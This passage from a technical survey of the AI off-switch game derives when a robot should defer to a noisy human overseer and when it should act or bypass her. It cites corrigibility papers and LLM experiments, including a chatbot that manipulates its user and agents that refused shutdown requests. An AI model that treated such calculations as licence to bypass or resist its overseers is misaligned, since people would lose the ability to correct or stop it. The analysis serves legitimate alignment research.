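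*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally defines the two readings. A robot is "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever that would make the human better off, whether or not she asks. It is "shutdown instructable" if it obeys shutdown orders, makes sure she asks for shutdown whenever she needs to, and never makes itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do harm. Every shutdown instructable robot is also shutdown aligned, but the reverse isn't true. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but it still shuts down at the right times because it has worked out what the user wants. The same chatbot would do harm if the user came to care only about being obeyed.

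In another example, the robot has two possible models of how a person will respond to manipulation, and it acts on the one it finds more likely. It earns more than 2/3 if the model is right and −2/3 if it is wrong. A robot that obeys instead of manipulating earns 2/3 whichever model is right.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable robot never leaves the human worse off on average, but only if she always asks for shutdown when carrying on would be worse for her. The guarantee still holds if she sometimes asks unnecessarily. It doesn't cover a Boltzmann human with any noise, because she sometimes lets a harmful plan through. An obedient car still benefits the toddler on the clear day, when deferring is worth 6.5, but in the ice storm it leaves her 3.5 worse off than if it had never asked.

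## How the robot's uncertainty offsets human noise

On the clear day, the car expects to gain μ = 10 by driving on, with σ = 5, and it does better to ignore a toddler with β = 20. It would do better to listen to her if it were sufficiently unsure of its estimate. With μ still at 10, the deference threshold β* = σ²/(2|μ|) reaches 20 when σ = 20. The car's estimated chance that driving on would do harm is then 31%, up from 2.3% at σ = 5.

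### An exchange rate between σ and β

The threshold formula gives the rate at which extra uncertainty makes up for extra noise. For the car, with μ = 10:

| Car's uncertainty σ | Chance that driving on does harm | Threshold β* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 15.9% | 5 |
| 20 | 30.9% | 20 |
| 40 | 40.1% | 80 |

Each time σ doubles, the robot's log-odds that a plan of a given size is good shrink to a quarter of their previous value, so the human can be four times as noisy and still match the robot.

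Doubling |μ| alone doubles the robot's log-odds and halves β*. If σ and |μ| both double, the chance of harm stays the same and β* doubles. A robot that is 84% sure of its plan can have a threshold of 0.5 (if μ = σ = 1) or 50 (if μ = σ = 100). Deference is therefore easier to justify in large decisions, but only if the human's β doesn't grow with the stakes.

In a plot with σ on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical axis, the boundary for μ = 1 is the parabola β = σ²/2. The robot defers below the curve and acts above it, so at σ = 2 it defers only when β is less than 2. For μ = −1 the curve is the same, but above it the robot switches itself off. A larger |μ| flattens the parabola and shrinks the region where the robot defers, and at μ = 0 the robot defers everywhere. The car with the toddler belongs in the upper left, where the robot is confident and the human is noisy. Deference can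 end if the robot learns more about U, which lowers σ, or if the human gets tired, which raises β.

The threshold β* is above zero however small σ is, so deferring in this game is always worthwhile if the human's noise is low enough. This result depends on her answering the exact question the robot has. A robot that must infer her wishes from her ordinary behavior may be impossible to correct even if she makes no mistakes.

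In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give an example in which a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. If the human wants the first shape, her only good move is to put a block at the side. If she wants the second, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good, so the robot expects her to choose each half the time. Let b be the robot's initial probability that she wants the first shape. After she puts a block at the side, Bayes' rule raises it to 2b/(1 + b). If b was below 1/3, the new probability is still below 1/2, so the robot completes the second shape even if she wants the first. Putting a block on top wouldn't help her either, because the robot would then add the side block and complete the second shape.

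Making the human more rational can't solve this, because the calculation already assumes that she never errs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead have the robot assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. Under that assumption, a block at the side is strong evidence that she wants the first shape, because she could have made clear that she wanted the second by placing a block on top.

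### When more uncertainty lowers Δ

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a more uncertain robot has a stronger incentive to preserve its off switch. This is always true if the human is rational and the robot's belief is normally distributed, because Δ then rises with σ at the rate φ(μ/σ), which is positive. For a noisy human, more uncertainty always raises the threshold β*, but it can lower Δ.

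Suppose μ = 1 and β = 0.2. The robot's alternative to deferring is to act, so Δ is the harm that the human's vetoes prevent minus the benefit lost when she blocks good plans:

| Robot's uncertainty σ | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0 | 0.007 | −0.007 |
| 0.3 | under 0.001 | 0.011 | −0.011 |
| 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.013 | −0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.013 | −0.010 |
| 0.63 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0 |
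| 1 | 0.078 | 0.011 | +0.068 |

At σ = 0.3, the robot is still almost certain that the plan is good, so it expects the human to prevent almost no harm. But it now gives more weight to values such as 0.5, and she is much more likely to block a plan worth 0.5 than a plan worth 1. The added uncertainty therefore increases the expected number of mistakes before it creates any real chance of harm for her to prevent. The harm prevented exceeds the benefit lost only when σ is above √(2β|μ|), which is 0.63 here.

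The dip occurs whenever |μ| is more than about 2.4β. Below that level, even a little uncertainty raises Δ.

In the basic game, the dip doesn't change what the robot does, because Δ is negative throughout it. But it can if the designers add a penalty for disabling the off switch. With a penalty of 0.01, the robot in the table would defer when almost certain, because it would gain only 0.007 by bypassing the human. At σ = 0.4 it would gain 0.012, so it would bypass her despite the penalty. A designer who made this robot slightly less certain, hoping to make it safer, would instead cause it to stop deferring.

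### How learning ends deference

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty σ as given, but a robot that can observe the world will reduce it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list the lack of outside information as an important limitation of their model. A simple extension shows how quickly such information can end deference.

Suppose that Rob, the hotel-booking assistant, can read reviews by travelers similar to Alice. Each review gives Rob a signal equal to U plus independent normal noise with variance s². Rob starts with a flat prior, meaning no opinion about U at all. After n signals, Rob's belief is normal. Its mean is the average of the signals, and its variance is s²/n. Let S be the sum of the signals, so that the mean is S/n. The threshold is then

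β* = (s²/n)/(2|S/n|) = s²/(2|S|).

The number of signals cancels, and Rob needs to keep track only of their sum. Rob defers as long as

|S| ≤ s²/(2β).

Since the sum grows by about U with each signal, deference ends after about s²/(2β|U|) signals. With s² = 4, β = 0.1 and U = 1, that is about 20. If the signals average exactly 1, Rob's belief changes as follows:

| Signals read | Rob's uncertainty σ | Threshold β* |
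|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 9. It also depends on how noisy Alice is, and halving her noise doubles the number of signals Rob needs. If she were perfectly rational, no number of signals would give Rob a reason to bypass her.

A robot with an informative prior follows almost the same rule. It adds μ/σ² from its prior to x/s² from each signal x, and defers as long as the total stays between −1/(2β) and 1/(2β). If Rob starts with μ = σ = 1 instead of a flat prior, the total starts at 1. Each signal adds about 0.25 and the limit is 5, so Rob stops deferring after about 16 signals.

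If Rob's model of the signals is correct, this isn't a bad outcome for Alice. The sum S is a random walk that drifts toward the correct side. When the signals are many and weak, the chance that S reaches the wrong limit first is 1/(1 + exp(|U|/β)), by a standard result about random walks. This is also Alice's error rate on the same plan, so Rob stops asking once the reviews are as reliable as she is. For a plan worth 1, Rob and Alice each have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of error. For a plan worth only 0.1, each is wrong about a quarter of the time, and Rob needs roughly 100 signals on average to reach a limit.

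The result is much worse if the signals share an error that Rob doesn't know about. Suppose the hotel is worth −1 to Alice, but the reviewers all love its nightclub, which raises every signal by 2, so the signals average 1. After about 20 of them, Rob books the room without asking, although Alice would have vetoed the booking almost every time. More reviews make Rob more confident because Rob wrongly treats the reviewers' errors as independent.

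### What a designer loses by adding uncertainty

A designer could try to keep a robot deferential by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a designer programs a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows the distribution of U across customers, perhaps from market research, and each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of her own U. Both U and the noise are normally distributed. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by telling it that these estimates are noisier than they are.

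The robot produced the most value on average when its σ matched the standard deviation of the true posterior, the belief that a correct use of Bayes' rule would give. Raising σ above that level increased Δ, and with it the robot's incentive to wait, but reduced the average value the robot produced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an underconfident robot will be ineffective.

The worked example with μ = 1 and a true σ of 1 shows how such losses arise. With a human of β = 1, the robot should act, which is worth 1, but if the designer sets σ above 1.41 and leaves μ unchanged, it defers and gets only 0.875. Too little uncertainty can also reduce value. With a human of β = 0.25, the robot should defer, which is worth 1.059, but if the designer sets σ below 0.71, it acts and gets only 1.

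When the robot had more actions to choose from, reaching the same Δ meant giving up more value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that oversight will be harder to encourage as an AI system's decisions become more complex. They point out that a completely uncertain robot can't tell which action to propose.

A veto can stop a bad plan but can't replace it with a better one. Suppose a robot has ten possible plans, whose values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the human is rational. If the robot proposes a plan at random, the average payoff is 0.40. If it can identify the best plan and proposes it, the average is 1.54. With only one plan available, both robots would average 0.40.

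The designer in this experiment knows the true distribution of U, so adding any uncertainty distorts the robot's prior. A designer who suspects that the prior is already wrong has a better reason to add uncertainty.

### A simulated robot that learns from choices

A real robot would have to estimate both μ and σ from data, and some common estimation methods produce no σ. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon simulated robots that learn a human's utility from her stated preferences. In their running example, the robot learns how much butter she likes in a risotto and can then switch to a new recipe, keep her usual one, or let her decide.

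In each of 1,000 runs, they drew a random utility function from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. They used it to generate 30 noisy preferences between pairs of options, and the robot estimated the utility function from these in one of four ways:

- The first method kept only the single most probable curve, with no measure of uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues treat this as equivalent to using an ordinary neural network.
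- The Laplace approximation added a normal distribution around that curve.
- Expectation propagation also used a normal distribution, but fitted its mean and spread more accurately.
- The last method worked with the true, skewed distribution by drawing samples from it.

The robot with the single best curve never deferred. The other three sometimes did, and they differed only slightly, although the sampling method came closest to the optimal decisions. The Laplace approximation takes the least computation of these three, so a robot may not need a computationally intensive estimate of its uncertainty to defer about as often as it should.

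The first robot never deferred, which follows from the theory because a robot with σ = 0 bypasses any human who can err. Benavoli and colleagues present this result as a confirmation of their proof. The human's noise was the same in every run, so the simulation doesn't test how σ and β trade off. The result also isn't an argument against neural networks in general, since developers can build networks that estimate their own uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues repeat the simulation in a follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, and narrow their warning to models that give only point predictions.

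In their equations, the uncertainty that matters is about U, the difference in utility between the new option and the current one. If the robot's errors about the two utilities are correlated, they partly cancel. Suppose it estimates each recipe's utility with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent, the variance of the difference is 4 + 4 = 8. If their correlation is 0.9, the variance is only 0.8, and the threshold for a Boltzmann human is ten times lower. So a robot could be very unsure how much someone likes risotto and still have little reason to ask her about the butter.

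### Tests on trained systems

To test the trade-off directly, researchers would give a trained agent an overseer who can veto its actions, vary how often the overseer is wrong, and measure how often the agent defers to her. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with language models or other trained agents, though several have studied parts of the problem.

The evidence is clearest for the robot's side of the trade-off. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gave eight language models tasks such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. It told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for that kind of case, then asked the model to either implement its answer or escalate to a human. Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, which is the direction the off-switch game predicts for a more confident robot.

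The models differed widely in how readily they escalated at a given level of confidence. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. For two models, the fitted line put this point above 100%, so they would tend to escalate even if their accuracy were 100%. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious.

When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju left out the accuracy figure, they inferred from the escalation rates that models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. They then trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, to calculate the expected cost of acting before it decided. It made the right choice almost every time, even on a dataset it hadn't trained on, but its score fell to about 84% without the accuracy figure. So a model can learn to apply a threshold reliably, but it also needs a good estimate of its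 own uncertainty. The experiment can't show how models respond to human noise, because the researchers counted the human's recorded decision as the correct answer.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how reliable a source has to be before its answers improve a model's accuracy. The required reliability generally rose with the model's own competence, much as a more confident robot requires a less noisy human. At 10% competence, eight of nine models became more accurate even when the source was always wrong, provided its answers were near misses. At higher competence, five of the models reached a range where a source whose errors were near misses lowered their accuracy, however rarely it erred. For all nine models, the optimal decision about whether to defer depended on more than the source. However, these results concern the effect of advice on accuracy, and the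 models kept the final decision.

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether seven models could use evidence about an unreliable partner well. Each of the 324 scenarios specified every probability and cost, so they could calculate the best choice at each of three stages. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose correctly at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, and the weakest did so in 56.5%.

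Several models adjusted in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In a contract-choice test, the best response was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and move to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and a more protective guaranteed contract after a failure.

Models also bought tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios where it was best not to test a partner's work, Sonnet bought a test in 29 and Gemini in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests across all the models, 61 would have had no value even if they were free, because no result could have improved the next decision. The veto test in the off-switch game relies on the same principle, that information is useful only if it could improve a decision. But the partners in these scenarios were collaborators who couldn't switch the model off.

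Classifiers that learn when to defer come closer to the missing experiment. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* trained classifiers on the recent record of a human expert whose reliability changed over time, for example through fatigue. On image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection, they adapted to these changes better than earlier methods. This shows that a trained system can track something like β and adjust how often it defers. But training rewarded the classifiers directly for sending each case to whoever would handle it best, so the result is only weak evidence about an agent that could evade a shutdown to finish a task.

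Experiments on shutdown have left out the operator's error rate. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded runs of AI agents and records whether the agents comply. Agents that refused gave reasons such as the importance of the task and doubts about whether the request was authorized. A high β corresponds to believing that an authorized operator often makes mistakes, not to doubting that the request is authorized.

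*The Oversight Game* (2025) trained two language models together on a setting that includes the off-switch game as a special case. One chose whether to act or ask, and the other, playing the human, chose whether to trust or oversee it. The paper leaves tests with human overseers to future work. In *EAPO* (2025), a model that could consult experts while solving mathematics problems scored about 7 points lower on average when the experts were wrong more than half the time. The comparison measured how many problems the model solved, so it does not show whether the model learned to ask less often.

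*AssistanceZero* (2025) gives a reason for caution in applying the threshold to trained assistants. It trained assistants for a building task using eight models of human behavior, then tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained on models of rational or Boltzmann-rational humans performed worst. The experiment measured how much of the structure the assistants helped to build, so it doesn't show when they would have deferred. But a robot that calculates β* from the Boltzmann formula relies on the same kind of human model.

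## How the threshold changes with other beliefs and other kinds of error

The threshold σ²/(2|μ|) holds for a normal belief and Boltzmann errors, but Wängberg and colleagues consider neither assumption realistic in most cases. With any belief and any kind of error, a robot that would otherwise act has to weigh the harm the human's vetoes would prevent against the benefit they would block. A different belief or kind of error changes both amounts, sometimes enough to reverse the robot's choice.

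### A formula for any belief

Suppose μ is positive, and let p(u) be the density that the robot's belief gives to U = u. If the human's errors are symmetric, she vetoes a plan worth −u with the same probability, π(u), with which she allows a plan worth u. Then

Δ = ∫₀^∞ u[p(−u)π(u) − p(u)(1 − π(u))] du.

The first term in the brackets is the harm she prevents by vetoing plans worth −u, and the second is the benefit she blocks by vetoing plans worth u. If μ is negative, p(u) and p(−u) swap. If her errors are asymmetric, 1 − π(−u) replaces π(u) in the first term.

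At each size u, the bracket is positive if the human's odds of being right are higher than the robot's odds that the plan is good, p(u)/p(−u). For a normal belief, this comparison has the same result at every size, but for most other beliefs the result varies with u. There is still at most one threshold, because the proof that noise lowers Δ doesn't depend on the shape of the belief.

### Rob's hotel beliefs

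In the original hotel story in *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) gives the assistant, Robbie, a uniform belief from −40 to 60. He adds that Robbie should be less inclined to wait if the human, Harriet, is more erratic. He does not put a number on the error, but the formula gives one for a Boltzmann-rational Alice.

If the room's value to Alice is between −40 and 40, gains and losses of the same size are equally likely, so Rob can only guess the sign. Alice does better than guessing as long as her noise is finite. But if the value is 40 or more in size, it must be a gain, because Rob's belief includes no loss that large, so Rob is certain to be right and any veto is a mistake.

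| Choice noise β | Gain from asking, sizes up to 40 | Loss from asking, sizes 40 to 60 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 6.5 | under 0.1 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 43 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The threshold is about 43, close to the 41.7 that the normal formula gives for a normal belief with the same mean and standard deviation (μ = 10, σ = 28.9). The rule that the human and the robot have equal error rates at the threshold is less accurate. At β = 43, Alice is wrong about 36% of the time, while Rob would be wrong 40% of the time if he booked without asking.

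The approximation is much worse for Rob's other belief, which is uniform from −10 to 90. Its standard deviation is also 28.9, but its mean is 40. The normal formula gives a threshold of 10.4, while the exact threshold is 6.6. If Alice has β = 10, Rob would ask if he used the normal formula, even though asking loses 0.5 on average. The formula is wrong here because a normal belief with this mean and spread includes losses well beyond 10, which Rob considers impossible. A perfect veto would be worth 1.09 under the normal belief but only 0.5 under the uniform one.

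### How much the shape of the belief matters

The same comparison for other beliefs shows errors in both directions:

| Robot's belief about U | Threshold from the normal formula | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −40 to 60 | 41.7 | 43 |
| Uniform from −10 to 90 | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| The same, with a 1% chance of −200 instead | 18.6 | 17 |
| +10 with probability 90%, otherwise −10 | 2.25 | 4.55 |
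| +10 with probability 99%, otherwise −10 | 0.20 | 2.18 |

In the last row, the normal formula is too strict by a factor of more than ten. The robot here is 99% sure its plan is good, but a bad plan would lose 10 units, and a Boltzmann human with low noise rarely misses a loss that large. The normal formula assumes that most bad plans are only slightly bad, and she is more likely to miss those.

The third row covers a rare disaster. Rob is 99% sure that the room is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, but allows a 1% chance that booking it would lose her 200, perhaps because her trip is cancelled and the hotel gives no refunds. That 1% raises the threshold from 6.6 to about 17, because even with β = 17, Alice would let a loss of 200 through only about once in 100,000 times.

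Russell also wants the robot's belief to include such possibilities because a robot that rules out the truth in advance can never learn it. In his example, a robot is certain that Harriet values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents when she values them at 12, and it ends up convinced that the answer is 25. He proposes giving some probability, however small, to every logically possible preference. In the off-switch game, this also has an immediate effect, because large losses that the robot considers unlikely can supply most of its reason to defer.

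The threshold depends on how fast those probabilities fall off. A Laplace belief has a sharp peak at μ and exponential tails, so extreme values are more likely than under a normal belief. Let b = σ/√2 be its scale. The robot's log-odds that a plan of size u is good are 2u/b up to u = μ and stay at 2μ/b for larger plans. The human's log-odds, u/β, keep rising, so she is always the better judge of the largest plans. If β is below b/2, or about 0.35σ, she is at least as good a judge at every size. The threshold therefore never falls below b/2, however large μ is, whereas under a normal belief it shrinks toward 0 as μ grows. With σ = 1, the two beliefs give nearly the same threshold at μ = 1, about 0.49 for the Laplace and 0.5 for the normal. At μ = 3, the normal threshold is 0.17 and the Laplace threshold is more than twice that.

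Without a normal belief, σ also no longer reliably measures the kind of uncertainty that supports deference. Russell says that the more randomly the human behaves, the more uncertain the robot has to be before it defers. This matches the threshold formula for a normal belief with a given mean, but it can fail for other beliefs. For example, a robot that expects a plan to lose 10 with probability 10% and to gain 40 otherwise has μ = 35, σ = 15 and a threshold of 10.3. If it becomes less sure about the size of the gain, which could now be 70 or 10 with equal probability, the mean stays at 35 and σ more than doubles, to 32, but the threshold drops to 6.6. This is because the possible loss and its probability are unchanged, but the plan may now be a small success, which the human is more likely to block by mistake.

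### Normal noise in place of logistic noise

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* keeps the normal belief and changes the human. She perceives each option's value with an independent, normally distributed error and picks the one that looks better. Her impression of U, the difference between the two, is then off by a normal error whose variance is twice that of each separate error. Let τ be the standard deviation of this combined error. She allows a plan worth U with probability Φ(U/τ). (The paper's introductory formula for her choice leaves out the doubling, but its payoff formulas include it.)

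Proposition 4.1 of the paper sorts the robot's decision into four cases:

- If the human is rational and the robot is certain of her utilities, neither alternative beats deferring.
- If she is rational and the robot is uncertain, deferring is always optimal.
- If she is noisy and the robot is certain, deferring is never optimal.
- If she is noisy and the robot is uncertain, deferring is optimal when its expected payoff is at least as high as that of the better alternative.

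The first three cases match the results for a Boltzmann human, which is good evidence that the general pattern doesn't depend on the logistic curve. The last case restates the question, although the paper does give a formula for the expected payoff. To get from there to a threshold, write s² = σ² + τ² for the variance of her impression as the robot predicts it, and m = |μ|/s. Stein's identity, with her policy Φ(U/τ) in it, gives

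Δ = (σ²/s)φ(m) − |μ|Φ(−m).

Setting this to zero gives the condition for the threshold:

σ²/s² = mΦ(−m)/φ(m).

Logistic noise gave a simple formula for the threshold but not for Δ. Normal noise gives one for Δ, but its threshold has to be found by a few steps of trial and error. For μ = σ = 1, the normal threshold is τ ≈ 0.88. This is close to the logistic model's 0.91, which is the standard deviation of the logistic error at the Boltzmann threshold β = 0.5. For the more confident robot with μ = 3, the normal threshold is 0.32 and the logistic one is 0.30. When |μ| is large compared with σ, the normal threshold is close to σ²/|μ|. Expressed as standard deviations, the two models' thresholds stay within about 12% of each other for all μ and σ.

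A designer therefore need not worry much about which bell-shaped error curve is right. It matters far more whether the human rarely makes mistakes about large gains or losses, as both models assume.

### A human who can't tell similar options apart

The paper also has a version with no randomness. The human has a limit of discernibility, the smallest difference in value she can notice. If the plan and shutdown differ by more than this limit, she chooses correctly. If they differ by less, she accepts both options, and the payoff from deferring becomes a set of two values, with a small penalty for her imprecision. The robot then needs a rule for comparing a set with a single number. A cautious robot defers only if the worse value in the set is good enough, while a bold one defers if the better value is.

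If the human flips a coin whenever she can't tell the options apart, deferring has a single payoff. For μ = σ = 1, deferring breaks even when the smallest difference she can detect is about 0.84, which means she guesses on 40% of plans. The robot does better without her only if that limit is higher.

With this kind of error, a robot that is certain of U may lose nothing by deferring. If it knows the plan is worth 1 and her limit is 0.84, she is sure to allow the plan. Benavoli and colleagues find the same in their version, where deferring is dominated only if the difference is within her limit. They nonetheless conclude that when the human's rationality is bounded, a robot must be uncertain to leave its switch alone. That conclusion is too strong for this model, but it holds when she can err at any stakes, as she can under Boltzmann or normal noise.

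### Errors at a constant rate

Some mistakes do not depend on the stakes. A person may mix up the buttons or answer a message meant for someone else. In the simplest model of such mistakes, she makes the wrong choice with fixed probability ε, whatever U is.

Let G be the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, and L the average size of the harm, with every positive U counted as 0. Then μ = G − L. A human with error rate ε allows 1 − ε of the good plans and ε of the bad ones, so deferring is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. If μ is positive, subtracting G − L gives

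Δ = L − ε(G + L).

If μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0 and Δ = G − ε(G + L). Deferring therefore pays as long as ε is below

min(G, L)/(G + L).

When Rob's belief ranges from −40 to 60, G is 18 and L is 8, so Alice can be wrong up to 31% of the time. When it ranges from −10 to 90, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, which gives the 1.2% limit mentioned earlier.

For the normal belief with μ = σ = 1, G is 1.083 and L is 0.083, which gives a threshold of 7.1%. A Boltzmann human at her own threshold is wrong 15.9% of the time, more than twice as often. The robot can tolerate more of her mistakes because they lose less. In this example a perfect veto is worth 0.083, and any human whose mistakes lose more than that on average isn't worth asking. The kind of error determines how many mistakes that amount will cover:

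| Kind of error (μ = σ = 1) | Break-even level | Average error rate | Average loss per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip below a limit of discernibility | limit of 0.84 | 20% | 0.42 |
| Normal noise | τ = 0.88 | 16.3% | 0.51 |
| Boltzmann noise | β = 0.5 | 15.9% | 0.53 |
| Constant error rate | ε = 7.1% | 7.1% | 1.17 |

A human with a constant error rate is as likely to block an excellent plan as a mediocre one, and as likely to allow a disaster as a small annoyance. The robot can therefore tolerate fewer errors from this human than from a Boltzmann human, and the gap widens as the robot becomes more confident. At μ = 3 and σ = 1, a Boltzmann human at the threshold errs about once in 740 choices, while a human with a constant error rate must err less than once in 7,800 for the robot to defer.

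A supervisor's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a robot should defer. Two supervisors who are both right 90% of the time can fall on opposite sides of the threshold if one errs mostly in trivial cases and the other errs equally often in all cases.

### Occasional lapses

Real supervisors probably combine both kinds of error. They judge noisily when they pay attention, and now and then they don't pay attention at all. Suppose that with probability λ the human has a lapse and decides by coin flip, and otherwise follows her usual policy. Since deferring to a coin flip loses |μ|/2, the incentive to defer becomes

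(1 − λ)Δ − λ|μ|/2,

where Δ is its value without lapses. Deferring pays only if λ is below Δ/(Δ + |μ|/2).

Suppose the human sometimes lapses and decides by coin flip. With μ = σ = 1, a 5% lapse rate lowers the threshold for β from 0.5 to about 0.4. If she has β = 0.25 when attentive, the robot should stop deferring once she lapses more than 10.6% of the time. Even if she is perfectly rational when attentive, the limit is 14.3%. This is twice the 7.1% limit for a constant error rate, because half of her coin flips are correct.

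In reinforcement learning, this last kind of policy is called ε-greedy. An ε-greedy agent takes the best action except for a fixed share of the time, when it picks at random. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which studies robots designed to preserve people's ability to reach their goals, assumes that its robot models people as either Boltzmann-rational or ε-greedy. The choice between these models matters in the off-switch game.

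Under the Boltzmann formula alone, every robot with a normal belief and some uncertainty should defer to a human whose noise is low enough. This is no longer guaranteed if the human also lapses. A robot with μ = 3 and σ = 1 gains at most 0.0004 by deferring, but loses 1.5 on average each time she lapses. If she lapses more than once in about 3,900 choices, the robot should not defer to her, however low her noise is the rest of the time.

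### Five statistics, or four

Approving by habit and vetoing out of nervousness are also errors that may ignore the size of U, but they are not symmetric. The five-statistic model of Wängberg and colleagues suits them well, because it gives the human one accuracy on good plans and another on bad plans. Call these a₊ and a₋. The other three statistics enter the payoffs only through G and L, so four numbers are enough:

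- Acting is worth G − L.
- Deferring is worth a₊G − (1 − a₋)L.
- Self-shutdown is worth 0.

Subtracting the value of deferring from the value of acting gives the right condition for the robot to prefer acting:

(1 − a₊)G > a₋L.

The left side is the benefit she would block, and the right side is the harm she would prevent. The robot prefers deferring over shutting itself down if a₊G > (1 − a₋)L.

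The preprint's main theorem misprints 1 − a₋ as a₋, as the case of a perfectly rational human shows. If Rob's belief runs from −40 to 60, asking her is worth 18, but the printed formula gives 10, the same as booking outright. The corollary's condition for acting can never hold because it omits the term G, which appears without explanation partway through the corollary's proof.

Under the corrected conditions, whether a supervisor's bias makes deferring a mistake depends on what the robot expects. A robot with μ = σ = 1 gains 0.042 by deferring to a human who approves every good plan but also half of the bad ones. If μ is −1, deferring to the same human loses 0.458 compared with self-shutdown. Deferring to a nervous supervisor, who stops every bad plan and half of the good ones, loses 0.458 when μ is 1 and gains 0.042 when μ is −1. So a robot that usually proposes good plans can tolerate a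 supervisor who approves too readily, but not a nervous one.

The model is exact for these supervisors because their accuracy doesn't vary with the size of the gain or loss. For a Boltzmann human, one step of the proof fails. It assumes that the good plans she allows have the same average value as all good plans, but she is more likely to block the less valuable ones.

The table breaks down the resulting error in the earlier example, with μ = σ = 1 and β = 0.5:

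| | Five statistics | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by vetoes | 0.059 | 0.068 |
| Benefit blocked by vetoes | 0.145 | 0.068 |
| Δ | −0.086 | 0 |

Most of the error is in the second row, where the model estimates the benefit lost at more than twice its actual value. The model also slightly underestimates the harm the human prevents, because she is more likely to catch the worse of the bad plans. Both errors make her look less useful than she is, so a robot that used the five statistics on a Boltzmann human would bypass her too soon.

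### The human who minimizes her own utility

Wängberg and colleagues wanted a fully game-theoretic treatment, but standard game theory assumes that players don't make mistakes. They therefore model the human as perfectly rational but possibly pursuing the wrong goal. She maximizes her utility with probability p and its negative with probability 1 − p. When she maximizes the negative, she and the robot are in a zero-sum game, in which whatever helps one hurts the other.

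Benavoli and colleagues object that this setting is artificial and that a person who minimizes her own utility is a counterintuitive model of irrationality. They add that the robot never learns anything about her preferences, although learning from human behavior is one of the principles behind assistance games, the wider family that includes the off-switch game.

The first objection doesn't change the robot's decision in the basic game. With only two options, the wrong choice is also the worst choice, so an accidental error and deliberate sabotage give the same payoff. The human moves last, so her motive can't affect a later decision by the robot. Every result above still holds as long as 1 − p matches her error rate at each value of U.

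The objection does matter once Alice has three options. Suppose she can choose between rooms worth 30, 25 and −40 to her. If she maximizes her utility 90% of the time and minimizes it otherwise, she gets 23 on average. A Boltzmann Alice with β = 10 misses the best room far more often, 38% of the time, but when she does, she nearly always chooses the room worth 25, so she averages 28. A robot that assumed her errors minimized her utility would treat her as a dangerous supervisor when she is only slightly careless. Wängberg and colleagues are right that any irrationality can be reduced to a probability of choosing suboptimally, but with more than two options this probability leaves out how bad the suboptimal choice is.

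### Mistakes that a second question can catch

In the game, the human answers only once, so whether she would repeat a mistake doesn't matter. It would matter if the robot could ask again. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a robot that checks a command with the human before obeying it. In a minimal model where she errs 10% of the time, the robot checks with her twice.

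A similar rule would make deference worthwhile in the worked example with μ = σ = 1, where a constant error rate of 10% exceeds the 7.1% limit. The robot could ask the human three times, follow her answer if all three agree, and otherwise start over. If her errors are independent, this raises the odds of a correct decision from 9:1 to 9³:1 and lowers her effective error rate to about 0.14%.

Three matching answers from a Boltzmann human raise the odds that her choice is correct from exp(|U|/β) to exp(3|U|/β), the same odds as one answer from a human with a third of the noise. Three matching answers from someone with β = 1.2 are therefore as good as one from someone with β = 0.4, and the worked example's threshold lies between these two values of β.

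Asking her three times doesn't help if her errors come from habit, because she would give the same wrong answer each time. Repeated questions also take up her time, which the basic game has no penalty for.

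## Costs of asking, private information and several robots

The threshold β* rests on four assumptions: asking is free, the human knows everything relevant about the plan, there is only one robot, and the robot ranks its options by expected value. Dropping any of these assumptions can change the noise level at which the robot should stop deferring, and in some cases no such level exists.

### When asking has a cost

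Suppose that deferring costs c, in the same units as U, because the human has to read the proposal and think about it. The robot then gains by deferring only if Δ is greater than c. For μ = σ = 1, Δ is 0.083 with a perfectly rational human, so if asking costs more than that, the robot should act without asking even her. If she has β = 0.25, the limit is 0.059. Each cost therefore has its own noise threshold:

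| Cost of asking c | Noise threshold for μ = σ = 1 |
|---|---|
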